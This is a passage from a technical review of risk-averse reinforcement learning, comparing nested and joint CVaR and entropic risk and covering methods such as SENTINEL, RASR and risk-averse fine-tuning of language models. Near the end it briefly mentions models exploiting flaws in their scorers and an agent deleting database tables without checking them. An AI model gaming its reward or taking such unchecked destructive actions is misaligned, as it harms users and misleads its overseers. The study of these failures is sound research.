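Chenreddy and Delage focus on ignorance about the values of actions. A popular method, SAC-N, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. It would value the coin-flip hedge from the discussion of BROIL at 0 instead of 5. Chenreddy and Delage take the worst case over a set of plausible values for all the actions together, which can preserve the value of such hedges. They also observe that avoiding risks from chance can create ignorance. For example, a factory that always replaces its machines early to avoid breakdowns will have little data on how old machines perform.

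Other work addresses the choice of α or the need for a model. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) lets the user change the risk measure after training, so one trained model can serve users with different attitudes to chance. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) learns per-step CVaR directly from observed transitions, without a model of the environment, but without an ensemble the method is averse only to chance.

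*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) questions whether offline agents need built-in pessimism. Its method keeps a posterior over models, as 1R2R does, but doesn't plan for the worst of them.

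## SENTINEL and one risk measure inside another

*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with a separate setting for each uncertainty, whereas 1R2R has a single setting for both. The agent applies one risk measure to chance and a second to the disagreement among several learned estimates. It also learns while it acts, so accidents during training matter.

### Composite risk

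The agent values each action with the nested risk measure from the first section, which Eriksson and colleagues call composite risk. Write α_A for the tail fraction that governs chance and α_E for the one that governs ignorance. The composite risk is then

F = CVaR at α_E, over θ, of { CVaR at α_A of (Z | θ) }

Eriksson and colleagues prove that F is coherent if both of its parts are. The parts can also be different risk measures.

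Suppose a car can overtake a truck or stay behind it, and four equally likely hypotheses give the following CVaRs over chance:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | Average | Composite, α_E = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 22 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 19.5 | 9 |
| Stay behind | 18 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 17.75 | 17 |

The worst quarter of four hypotheses is one hypothesis, so each row's composite value is its lowest number, and the car stays behind.

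At α_A = 1, the inner CVaR becomes an ordinary mean, which leaves only epistemic risk aversion, as in BROIL. The currency company from the previous section could use this setting. At α_E = 1, the agent averages over hypotheses instead. When both are 1, the agent is risk-neutral.

When α_A is below 1, the outer measure also responds to uncertainty about how noisy an action's returns are. Suppose one hypothesis gives an action a sure return of 5, and another gives it a coin flip between 0 and 10. The expected returns are equal, so BROIL would measure no risk. At α_A = 0.5 the CVaRs are 5 and 0, and a cautious α_E lowers the action's value because they differ.

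### Four networks with different data

SENTINEL represents the hypotheses with an ensemble of categorical networks like C51, each of which learns probabilities for 51 possible returns. Most of the experiments use four networks. The agent adds each transition it observes to each network's dataset with probability 1/3, independently for each network. The networks therefore learn from different samples and should disagree most where data are scarce. With four networks, about 20% of transitions are not added to any dataset.

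To choose an action, the agent does the following:

1. For each possible action, calculate the CVaR at α_A of every network's return distribution.
2. Weight the networks by how far each one's distribution is from the ensemble's average.
3. Apply the outer CVaR at α_E to the weighted results.
4. Take the action with the highest value.

Each network's training update also assumes that the agent will choose its next action this way. SENTINEL uses the same tail fractions in every state, so it shares the flaw that Lim and Malik found in greedy CVaR. The networks all learn from the same observed rewards, so their disagreement can't reveal a misspecified reward.

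A larger ensemble helps even without risk aversion. In CartPole, a risk-neutral agent let the pole fall 5,332 times during training with one network, 4,358 times with four and 3,533 times with eight. But eight networks took about 35 times as long to train as one.

### The sign in the weighting formula

Some networks may be far too optimistic or pessimistic, so Eriksson and colleagues want outliers to count for less. They adapt a rule from online learning called follow the regularised leader. Let ℓᵢ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's average distribution and that of network i, which grows as the two move apart. The printed weight is

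wᵢ = exp(λℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λℓⱼ)

with λ ≥ 0. This gives outliers more weight, the opposite of what the text describes. The appendix repeats the plus sign. In its example, three networks have divergences of 0.48, 0.92 and 0.74, and at λ = 1 they get weights of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34. The appendix adds that a very large λ puts all the weight on the second network, which it calls the most similar to the average, although that network has the largest divergence. With a minus sign the weights would be 0.41, 0.27 and 0.32, which fits the description.

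Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Robustness During Learning, Interaction and Adaptation for Autonomous Driving* (2023), includes the algorithm, but the overview doesn't give the formula. There seems to be no public code that would show which sign the experiments used.

Another problem with the printed algorithm is that it multiplies each network's CVaR by its weight and then applies the outer CVaR to the products. A weight should set how much a network's estimate counts, but here it also changes the estimate itself. Suppose all four networks give an action a CVaR of 20, with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The products are 8, 4, 4 and 4, so at α_E = 0.25 the action is worth 4. A second action has a CVaR of 17 under every network and equal weights, so it is worth 4.25. The agent picks the second action, although every network gives the first a higher CVaR.

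These two problems may partly cancel out. When returns are positive, as in the highway experiment below, a small weight makes a network's estimate look pessimistic, so the outer CVaR is more likely to select it. The printed plus sign gives small weights to networks near the average, so outliers tend to drop out of the tail, whereas a minus sign would give outliers more influence on the decision. In CartPole, λ = 1 led to fewer falls than smaller or larger values, so the weights seem to have helped in whatever form the code used.

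### Adding two variances

An alternative to nesting is to measure the two uncertainties separately and add them. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Depeweg et al. (2018) and *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) both penalise a weighted sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric variance. Eriksson and colleagues object that variance isn't a coherent risk measure. For example, doubling every return quadruples the variance. Variance also penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it.

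Clements and colleagues start from networks that learn N quantiles of the return. Write yᵢ(θ) for the i-th quantile according to a network with parameters θ. The total variance then splits into two parts:

- epistemic: the variance of yᵢ(θ) across networks, averaged over the quantiles
- aleatoric: the variance across quantiles, after averaging each quantile over the networks

Two networks are enough to estimate both the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Suppose one has quantiles of 0 and 10 and the other has 4 and 14. Half the mean squared difference between them is 8, which estimates the epistemic part, and their covariance is 25, which estimates the aleatoric part. The spread of one network's quantiles would be a worse estimate of the aleatoric part, because the network's errors add to it. Independent networks make unrelated errors, which don't affect the covariance on average.

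But their algorithm, UA-DQN, penalises only the aleatoric part, not the sum. It subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean return, then draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on the result, with a variance proportional to the epistemic part. The agent takes the action with the highest draw. This technique, Thompson sampling, encourages the agent to explore actions it knows little about.

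Clements and colleagues tested UA-DQN on a small grid with a cliff. The route along the edge had an expected return of 4.8, but on each windy tile the agent had a 5% chance of being blown off. The safe route always returned 4. With λ = 0.5, UA-DQN learned to take the safe route. A version that used a single network's spread as its aleatoric estimate also learned this, but more slowly and with more falls during training.

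### The additive CVaR

Eriksson and colleagues replace the variances with CVaR to get an additive measure they can compare with their own. This measure is the sum of an aleatoric term and an epistemic term, but in their proof the epistemic term cancels part of the aleatoric one, leaving only the average of the networks' CVaRs. In their theorem, they therefore identify the additive form as composite risk with α_E = 1.

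The theorem also guarantees that the composite value is never higher than the additive one, in terms of returns. This follows from the adversary form of CVaR, in which an adversary may change the probabilities of the hypotheses. The adversary can always leave them unchanged, which gives the additive value, so its best choice gives that value or a lower one. The two values are equal when all the hypotheses agree.

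An agent that uses the additive CVaR is averse to aleatoric risk but neutral towards epistemic risk. In the table above, it would overtake, because overtaking has the higher value (19.5 against 17.75).

In a numerical test, Eriksson and colleagues drew 100 normal distributions with random means, variances and weights, and treated each as a hypothesis. They compared the additive and composite forms with the CVaR of data pooled from all 100. They report that, over 100 runs, the additive form was too optimistic and the composite form came closer to the pooled CVaR, especially for α up to 0.5.

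The additive form must be too optimistic here, but the second finding is hard to reproduce from their description. They drew the means from a standard normal and the variances from an inverse-gamma with shape 2 and scale 1. For a large mixture of this kind, the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is about −2.5. The additive value is about −1.6 and the composite value about −3.9, so the composite form has the larger error and is too pessimistic. Matching the pooled CVaR is also a weak reason to use composite risk, because an agent could calculate the pooled value directly by averaging its networks' distributions.

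### The highway experiment

The main test is a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. The reward depends on speed and on keeping to the right-hand lane, among other things. An episode ends after 40 steps or when a vehicle crashes. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, and both of SENTINEL's tail fractions were 0.25. The table shows averages over 20 runs, plus or minus one standard error:

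| Agent | Averse to | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.25 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDQN | Neither | 23.30 ± 0.36 | 14.29 ± 0.80 | 1,252 ± 170 |
| VDQN with CVaR | Chance | 24.39 ± 0.50 | 16.64 ± 1.25 | 871 ± 171 |
| UA-DQN | Chance | 24.46 ± 0.29 | 16.90 ± 0.44 | 1,061 ± 14 |
| One categorical network | Neither | 25.96 ± 0.51 | 19.50 ± 1.44 | 840 ± 150 |
| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | Neither | 26.56 ± 0.32 | 20.88 ± 1.25 | 617 ± 100 |
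| SENTINEL, additive | Chance | 26.82 ± 0.42 | 21.54 ± 1.40 | 646 ± 128 |
| SENTINEL, composite | Both | 27.43 ± 0.13 | 24.16 ± 0.54 | 341 ± 44 |

The composite agent did best on all three measures. Among the SENTINEL agents, it also varied least between runs, with a standard deviation of 196 crashes, while the additive agent's was 571. Training took about ten hours per run, compared with three for a single categorical network.

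The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, because those agents differ only in α_E. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 cut crashes by 304, about 2.3 standard errors of the difference, which is fair evidence that aversion to disagreement between the networks helped. Aversion to chance alone made no visible difference, since the additive agent crashed 29 more times than the risk-neutral ensemble, well within the noise.

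This pattern suggests that epistemic caution accounted for most of the effect, which would fit Eriksson's view, mentioned in the first section, that driving involves little chance. But the table has no agent that is averse only to epistemic risk. Such an agent, with α_A set to 1 and α_E left at 0.25, would have shown whether the inner CVaR contributed anything.

The other risk-averse agents are poor comparisons for SENTINEL. VDQN fits a single normal distribution to the returns, which can't represent a separate cluster of crashes. Adding CVaR to VDQN reduced crashes from 1,252 to 871, but a single categorical network without risk aversion did about as well. The gap between 871 and SENTINEL's 341 therefore reflects the type of network and the ensemble as well as the risk measure.

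Eriksson and colleagues label UA-DQN as sensitive to both uncertainties, although its rule rewards epistemic uncertainty. They also set λ to 0.1, a fifth of the value used in the cliff test. For normally distributed returns, that penalty is equivalent to CVaR at an α of about 0.95, so UA-DQN was close to risk-neutral. Its 1,061 crashes are therefore weak evidence on whether adding the two uncertainties is worse than nesting them.

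Caution also didn't lower the mean return in this environment. A crash ends the episode and forfeits the remaining rewards, and the reward function favours safe driving, so the composite agent had the highest mean return as well as the fewest crashes. The experiment doesn't show how much using composite risk would reduce the mean return when safety and reward conflict.

Eriksson and colleagues use the number of crashes as a proxy for epistemic risk, but a car can also crash by chance, such as when another driver changes lanes unexpectedly. The agents also took random actions to explore, constantly at first and 1% of the time by the end, and these can cause crashes too. The count covers the whole of training, so an agent that learns faster will have fewer crashes whatever its attitude to risk. A more direct test would freeze the trained agents and count their crashes in kinds of traffic that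 were rare or absent during training.

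## Nested and joint risk measures compared

SENTINEL puts one CVaR inside another, while Rigter and colleagues' Bayes-adaptive planner applies a single CVaR to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together. If all the tail fractions are equal, the two measures give the same value to any policy that faces only one kind of uncertainty. Gamble and Contested in the first section were such policies, so both were rejected under either measure. The two values can differ when a policy faces both kinds.

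### What each adversary may do

Both measures can be written as the lowest mean that an adversary can reach. Let p(θ) be the posterior probability of hypothesis θ. The adversary multiplies p(θ) by a factor δ(θ), and it multiplies the probability of each chance outcome under θ by a factor ξ_θ. The value of the policy is then

min over δ and ξ of Σ over θ of p(θ) δ(θ) E[ξ_θ Z | θ]

The distorted probabilities must still add up to one, both across hypotheses and within each hypothesis. Only the limits on the factors differ:

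| | Factor on a hypothesis, δ | Factor on a chance outcome, ξ | Product, δ · ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR at α_E and α_A | at most 1/α_E | at most 1/α_A | no limit of its own |
| Joint CVaR at α | no limit of its own | no limit of its own | at most 1/α |

If δ is at most 1/α_E and ξ is at most 1/α_A, their product is at most 1/(α_E · α_A). A joint adversary with tail fraction α_E · α_A therefore has every option the nested adversary has, so nested CVaR is never lower than joint CVaR at α_E · α_A. For example, if both fractions are 0.1, nested CVaR is never lower than joint CVaR at 0.01.

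Setting one of the two fractions to 1 turns that CVaR into an average. If the other fraction is α, the result is either CVaR across hypotheses, which BROIL uses at λ = 0, or the average over hypotheses of CVaR over chance. Both are always at least as high as joint CVaR at the same α, so joint CVaR is at least as cautious as either one-sided measure.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) studies the same question for risks that unfold over time. It shows that one coherent measure is always at least as cautious as another exactly when its adversary's set of distortions contains the other's. When α_E, α_A and α are all equal, neither nested CVaR's set nor joint CVaR's set contains the other. To guarantee that nested CVaR is at least as cautious as joint CVaR, a designer would have to keep α_E at α and replace the inner CVaR with the worst possible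 outcome.

### Each measure can be the more cautious one

Suppose a policy returns −90 if a bad hypothesis and bad luck coincide, and 10 otherwise. The bad hypothesis and the bad luck each have probability 0.1, and the combination has probability 0.01.

At α = 0.1, the joint adversary can raise the probability of the −90 outcome to 0.1, which gives a value of 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The nested adversary can make first the bad hypothesis and then the bad luck certain, so nested CVaR with both levels at 0.1 is −90. If the alternative is a sure loss of 5, an agent using the joint measure chooses the policy, while one using the nested measure chooses the loss.

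Neither of the nested measure's two settings would produce this caution alone, since the policy is worth 0 with either α_A or α_E at 1. The joint measure rejects the policy only when α falls below about 0.067, while the nested measure, with α_A and α_E equal, rejects it when they fall below about 0.26.

In the second example, joint CVaR is instead the more pessimistic measure. Four hypotheses are equally likely, and a policy incurs a loss of 1 with probability 1 under the first and 1/3 under each of the others. Otherwise its return is 0. The overall probability of a loss is one half, so joint CVaR at α = 0.5 is −1. For nested CVaR with both levels at 0.5, the inner value is −1 under the first hypothesis and −2/3 under each of the others. The worst half of the hypotheses is the first and any one of the others, and their average is −5/6. Given a choice between the policy and a sure loss of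 0.9, the joint agent takes the sure loss and the nested agent takes the policy.

The joint adversary does better here because it can trade one factor against the other. It makes the last three hypotheses two thirds as likely as before, so it can triple the chance of a loss within each. The nested adversary can at most double that chance, however little weight it gives the hypothesis.

### Entropic risk makes the two equal

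For entropic risk with the same b at both levels, the nested and joint values always coincide. Write V(θ) for the inner value:

V(θ) = −(1/b) log E[exp(−bZ) | θ]

Rearranging gives exp(−bV(θ)) = E[exp(−bZ) | θ]. The outer measure needs the average of the left-hand side over hypotheses, and the average of the right-hand side is just E[exp(−bZ)]. So

−(1/b) log E[exp(−bV(θ))] = −(1/b) log E[exp(−bZ)]

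which is the joint value. The outer exponential undoes the inner logarithm, a cancellation that CVaR lacks.

With different values, b_A for chance and b_E for hypotheses, the cancellation fails and the measure can tell the two uncertainties apart. The three policies from the first section show the effect:

| b_A | b_E | Steady | Gamble | Contested | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.68 | −0.68 | Steady |
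| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 6.56 | −0.68 | Gamble |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.68 | 6.56 | Contested |

Entropic risk falls as b rises, so the nested value always lies between the joint values at b_A and b_E. A designer can therefore set the two attitudes separately without making the agent more cautious than the joint measure would at the stricter setting. Nested CVaR can make the agent more cautious than that, as the −90 in the first example shows.

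The normal case makes the trade-off explicit. If chance has standard deviation σ_A under every hypothesis and the expected returns vary around μ₀ with standard deviation σ_E, the nested entropic value is

μ₀ − (b_A/2) σ_A² − (b_E/2) σ_E²

Each uncertainty has its own price. In 1R2R's formula, by contrast, the square root makes ignorance count for less where the environment is noisy.

### RASR and what the equality buys

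Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, use the entropic equality to plan against both uncertainties with ordinary dynamic programming. They assume that the transition model is drawn afresh from the posterior at every step. Their recursion is

v_t(s) = max over a of { entropic risk at bγᵗ of r(s, a) + γ v_{t+1}(S′) }

where the next state S′ follows the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know only the state and the time, with no running total, threshold or tail fraction, and some optimal policy is deterministic.

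The caution parameter b shrinks over time because entropic risk depends on scale. The entropic risk of c times a return equals c times the risk of the original return, computed with bc in place of b. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the parameter at that step is bγᵗ. At γ = 0.95, it halves about every 13 or 14 steps. The agent becomes nearly risk-neutral about the distant future, so the algorithm can switch to a risk-neutral policy after a fixed number of steps with little loss.

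If the model is redrawn at each step, an agent that is averse only to chance in the averaged model optimises the full objective. If one model persists for the whole episode, the nested and joint values are still equal, but the averaged probabilities change with each observation, so the planner has to track the history, as in a Bayes-adaptive process. Hau and colleagues leave persistent models, like those in the betting game, to future work.

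They also plan for entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is coherent and easier to interpret than b:

EVaR_α(Z) = max over b > 0 of { entropic risk at b + (1/b) log α }

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α. For Gamble at α = 0.2, EVaR is about −15.9 and CVaR is −5. Nested and joint EVaR differ, so the method optimises the joint version. It solves the entropic problem for a grid of b values and keeps the best policy.

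The experiments used three small problems. In river-swim, the model is only slightly uncertain but the uncertainty matters a lot. In the population problem, the uncertainty is large but matters little. An inventory problem combines the two. The table shows EVaR at α = 0.01 for some of the methods:

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| The same with constant b | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
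| Entropic risk across models only | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| CVaR across models only | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| CVaR over chance, averaged model | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

In the population problem, the two methods averse only to model uncertainty did worse than the risk-neutral one. The test setup favours RASR, because RASR optimises EVaR, the measure used for scoring, and assumes that the model is redrawn at every step, as it was in the tests. Hau and colleagues report that RASR also did better when they scored river-swim and the population problem by VaR and CVaR.

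### One measure over a posterior, another inside it

Several recent papers nest risk measures using a full Bayesian posterior. In *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) apply an inner risk measure to chance and an outer one to the posterior at every step, updating the posterior during the episode. The agent's action depends on its state and its beliefs. The cases they work out in detail include CVaR inside CVaR. They prove that dynamic programming solves the finite-horizon problem and that, under some conditions, the optimal values and policies converge to the true ones as data accumulate. In a betting task, their method gave steadier results than conventional risk-averse and worst-case planning, particularly with few historical records.

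Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar recursion but hold the posterior fixed while they plan. With CVaR at both levels, it is

V(s) = max over a of CVaR at α_E, over models, of { CVaR at α_A, over next states, of r + γV(s′) }

The agent repeatedly acts for a while, updates its posterior and solves this equation again. Its values converge to within a chosen tolerance of the best risk-averse values under the true model. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples this requires. The bound contains a term proportional to 1/(α_E · α_A)², which is 10,000 times its risk-neutral size when both fractions are 0.1. Actual learning may need far fewer samples.

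One of their tests is a game in which the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and may bet on whether the next count will be higher or lower. The true chance of heads is 0.6. Once the agent knows this, the inner measure alone determines its play:

| Inner measure | Bets on a higher count | Bets on a lower count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | at 5 heads or fewer | at 7 or more |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | at 4 or fewer | at 8 or more |
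| CVaR at α = 0.2 | at 1 or fewer | at 8 or more |

The outer measure had no noticeable effect on the agent's final policy. But when Han and colleagues moved partly trained agents to games with a different chance of heads, an outer CVaR at 0.6 gave a lower worst-case cost than an outer mean, regardless of the inner measure.

Their option-hedging test on Chinese stock indices is less favourable to the outer CVaR. The seller lost 401 yuan on the CSI 300 with the outer CVaR and 96 yuan with an outer mean. On the SSE 50, the losses were 190 and 99 yuan. Each figure comes from a single year of prices, so it is weak evidence about rare losses. All four runs used the mean as the inner measure, so they test only epistemic caution.

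Wang and colleagues also left aleatoric risk out of their risk measure when they tested their policy gradient. In Frozen Lake, a small grid task, the inner loss was the expected cost, and the best possible cost was 32.50. With only five observed transitions, the average true cost was 33.89 using the mean as the outer measure and 32.85 using CVaR at 0.1, compared with 37.06 for a policy planned on the single best-fitting model. With 50 transitions, the mean and CVaR gave costs of 32.78 and 32.74. Risk aversion across models therefore lowered even the average cost when data were scarce, but made little difference with 50 transitions.

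Their paper also explains why unknown dynamics are harder to plan for than BROIL's unknown rewards. Under one set of dynamics, any mixture of two policies' expected visits belongs to some single policy, which makes BROIL a linear programme. With several candidate dynamics, one policy has to produce the mixed visits under all of them, and such a policy may not exist. The method of Wang and colleagues may therefore miss the best policy for a fixed posterior.

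### The case for separate settings

A nested measure lets a designer be more averse to epistemic risk than to aleatoric risk, which would suit the company that exchanges currency every day. It also adjusts sensibly to new data. In the first example, a joint measure needs α = 0.01 to treat the −90 as certain, and it would still apply that α to aleatoric risk after the data had shown which hypothesis was true. The nested measure would go back to CVaR at 0.1.

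Joint CVaR can also lead an agent to make a choice that it would reject whichever hypothesis it learned was true. Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely. Under A, a policy always returns −20. Under B, it returns −100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the policy's CVaR is −20 under either hypothesis, but its joint CVaR is −28, because the worst half of all cases includes every −100. An agent using joint CVaR would therefore choose a sure −24 over the policy, but would prefer the policy after learning that either hypothesis was true. The policy's nested CVaR is −20, so this reversal can't happen with the nested measure. Iancu and colleagues give a similar example and note that critics regard such reversals as irrational.

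Han and colleagues argue for nesting on grounds of fairness. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. They prefer a nested measure to a joint CVaR at 0.05. The nested measure applies CVaR at 0.05 across people within each possible distribution, then CVaR at 0.5 across the distributions. They say it offers "stronger fairness and rationality".

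Whether the joint or the nested measure is more cautious depends on the distributions. If there is a 10% chance that everyone earns nothing and otherwise everyone earns 100, the joint value is 0 and the nested value is 80, so the joint measure is more cautious. If instead there is a 50% chance that the poorest 5% earn nothing while everyone else earns 100, and otherwise everyone earns 100, the joint value is 50 and the nested value is 0. Nesting reliably separates the question of how poor a group to consider from the question of how sure to be about its earnings.

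### The case for one number

Joint CVaR at 0.1 is easy to explain as the average return in the worst tenth of cases, according to the agent's beliefs. An auditor can estimate it by drawing a hypothesis, simulating an episode, repeating this 1,000 times and averaging the lowest 100 returns. Nested CVaR requires many episodes under each hypothesis. With 100 hypotheses and 100 episodes each, an estimate with both levels at 0.1 also averages 100 returns but requires 10,000 episodes. The result is harder to explain because it isn't the average of any fixed share of all cases. Iancu and colleagues also point out that a single measure is easier to calibrate from data and to apply across a business, whereas a composition of measures has no immediate relation to the measures that make it up.

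In interviews, managers also worried that composed measures would be too conservative. Nesting the measures at every step makes them more conservative. In Han and colleagues' coin game experiments, the strictest pair of CVaR fractions was 0.5 on chance and 0.6 on models. Even these mild-sounding fractions let the adversary multiply the probability of a particular ten-step sequence by up to about 170,000, compared with 10 for a CVaR at 0.1 applied once. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* adds that the value of a measure nested over time can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. Applying each CVaR once to whole episodes avoids both problems but gives up the simple recursion over states.

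The product rule lets a designer combine the two approaches by splitting a joint fraction they can defend, such as 0.1, into two fractions, such as 0.2 for hypotheses and 0.5 for chance. The nested value is then never lower than the joint value, so the nested measure can't be more cautious than the joint one, but it may give less protection. In the four-hypothesis example, splitting 0.5 into two equal factors of about 0.71 raises the value from −1 to −0.66. The designer should therefore also report the joint CVaR of the chosen policy.

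## Language models trained to avoid low-scoring outputs

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring function rates it, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Several recent methods apply a risk measure to these ratings, mostly to prevent rare but very bad responses. Each uses one fixed scoring function, so these methods are averse to aleatoric risk but don't account for epistemic uncertainty about the scores.

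### What chance means for a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is certain because the chosen token is added to the text. The score usually comes once, at the end, and the same text always gets the same score. Randomness therefore comes from two sources, which prompt is drawn from the dataset and which tokens the model samples. An agent that uses tools faces a third source, because it may be unable to see the state of the files or databases it works on.

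A method can select the worst fraction α of responses across all prompts or separately for each prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are hostile, and replies to them score −2 or −1 with equal probability. Replies to the friendly half score 3 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the pooled tail contains every reply to a hostile prompt and no replies to friendly ones, even those that score 0, so the CVaR is −1.5. When computed separately for each prompt, the CVaR is −2 for hostile prompts and 2.4 for friendly ones, which averages 0.2. Pooling counts the chance of drawing a difficult prompt as part of the risk.

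### Risk-averse fine-tuning

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The modified method generates one response to each of 128 prompts, pools the responses, and updates the model using only those with the lowest returns.

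Training discards the highest-scoring responses gradually so that the model can first learn from its successes. The first 30 updates use the whole batch. Later updates discard more and more of the highest-scoring responses until only a share α of the batch remains, which was 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for Wikipedia comments. The film-review model trained for 194 updates, and only about the last ten used the final share of 0.4.

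Chaudhary and colleagues run the standard algorithm PPO on the selected responses, which are those that scored worst, and centre the advantages on zero, so the better choices within this tail become more likely. This differs slightly from the CVaR gradient described earlier, which only makes actions in the tail less likely.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, on three tasks. It had to continue film reviews positively, and continue Wikipedia comments and passages of web text without toxic language. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, and a toxicity classifier scored the other two. The table shows average scores on the hardest prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs where available. Higher is better:

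| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark, an earlier "unlearning" method | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

Two other baselines, a prompt that asked for suitable text and a method that adjusts token probabilities using extra models, did little or no better than plain GPT-2. The gain over ordinary RLHF is clearest for Wikipedia comments and is only about two standard errors for film reviews.

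Chaudhary and colleagues define the reported tail by the score of the prompt, for example −2.5 or below for film reviews, and then average over the responses, so these figures are not CVaRs. A rare toxic reply to a harmless prompt wouldn't appear in the tail.

The risk-averse model also had a higher average score over all prompts (on web text, 4.58 compared with 4.29), which is surprising because RLHF maximises the average. Concentrating on hard prompts may have made training more efficient, or the risk-averse model may have drifted further from the reference model. On film reviews, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Training a model with ordinary RLHF and a weaker drift penalty would help distinguish these explanations.

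The same classifiers provided the training reward and scored the results, so the evaluation could miss flaws that the reward did not penalize. In one sample, the prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which makes little sense in that review but scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's continuation.

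### A risk level set at run time

A model trained this way has a fixed level of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose the level of caution for each request. It applies CVaR separately to each prompt. During training, the model writes 32 responses per prompt, and a small network predicts the threshold σ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The language model has five sets of small weight adjustments, which another network mixes in proportions that depend on α. Stating α in the prompt instead worked less well.

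They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. Two tasks used the film reviews and web text again, with the same classifiers. The third, Safe-RLHF, used prompts that may draw out harmful answers, and a cost model scored the harm. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the lowest-scoring share. The Safe-RLHF results for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, include the following:

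| Model | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model performs nearly as well as separate models trained for each risk level, and changing its input α affects its results. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.16 to 0.46, the score for the worst fifth of outputs fell from 8.55 to 6.12.

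It is less clear why a user would raise α on this task. The model trained at α = 0.1 scores 9.14 at α = 0.8, almost as high as the model trained at 0.8. Liu and colleagues argue that too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, but the harm score does not measure helpfulness or variety.

The results reported for two larger models show a strange pattern. For Pythia-2.8B on Safe-RLHF, the scores of the untrained model, the prompted model and all five fixed-α models are exactly 0.05 higher than for Pythia-70M at every test level. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they are 0.11 to 0.13 higher. Scores from separate training runs on such different models would not normally differ by a constant, so these results shouldn't count as independent confirmation until someone explains the pattern.

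The scores above come from the same cost model that guided training. As a partly independent check, Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma-4-31B, to rate the safety of the responses. On Safe-RLHF, it rated responses from the models trained for each level as safer than those from the risk-conditioned model in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons. It almost never rated the untrained model's responses as safer.

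This suggests that the gains over the untrained model aren't specific to one scorer. But the comparison didn't include ordinary RLHF, so it doesn't show what risk aversion added. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the worst responses are. Liu and colleagues warn that their models may exploit flaws in the scorers, and they suggest having people rate the worst responses in future work.

### Tail-aware post-training for agents

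In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) study agents that may cause damage while carrying out harmless requests. In one task, an agent must retire three old database tables. It can delete them all with one call, but there is a 10% chance that they contain data stored nowhere else. It can check first, but this slightly reduces its reward.

Their method modifies GRPO, a popular algorithm in which the model attempts the same request many times. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, zᵢ, is the attempt's advantage. TAP replaces it with one based on entropic risk:

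Aᵢ = 1 − G exp(−b zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−b zⱼ)

where G is the number of attempts, 32 in the experiments, and b is 2. The tail therefore consists of attempts that earned much less than others at the same request. Suppose a group contains the following:

| Attempts | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 act directly and succeed | 1 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 2 act directly and cause harm | −0.5 | −3.59 | −14.85 |
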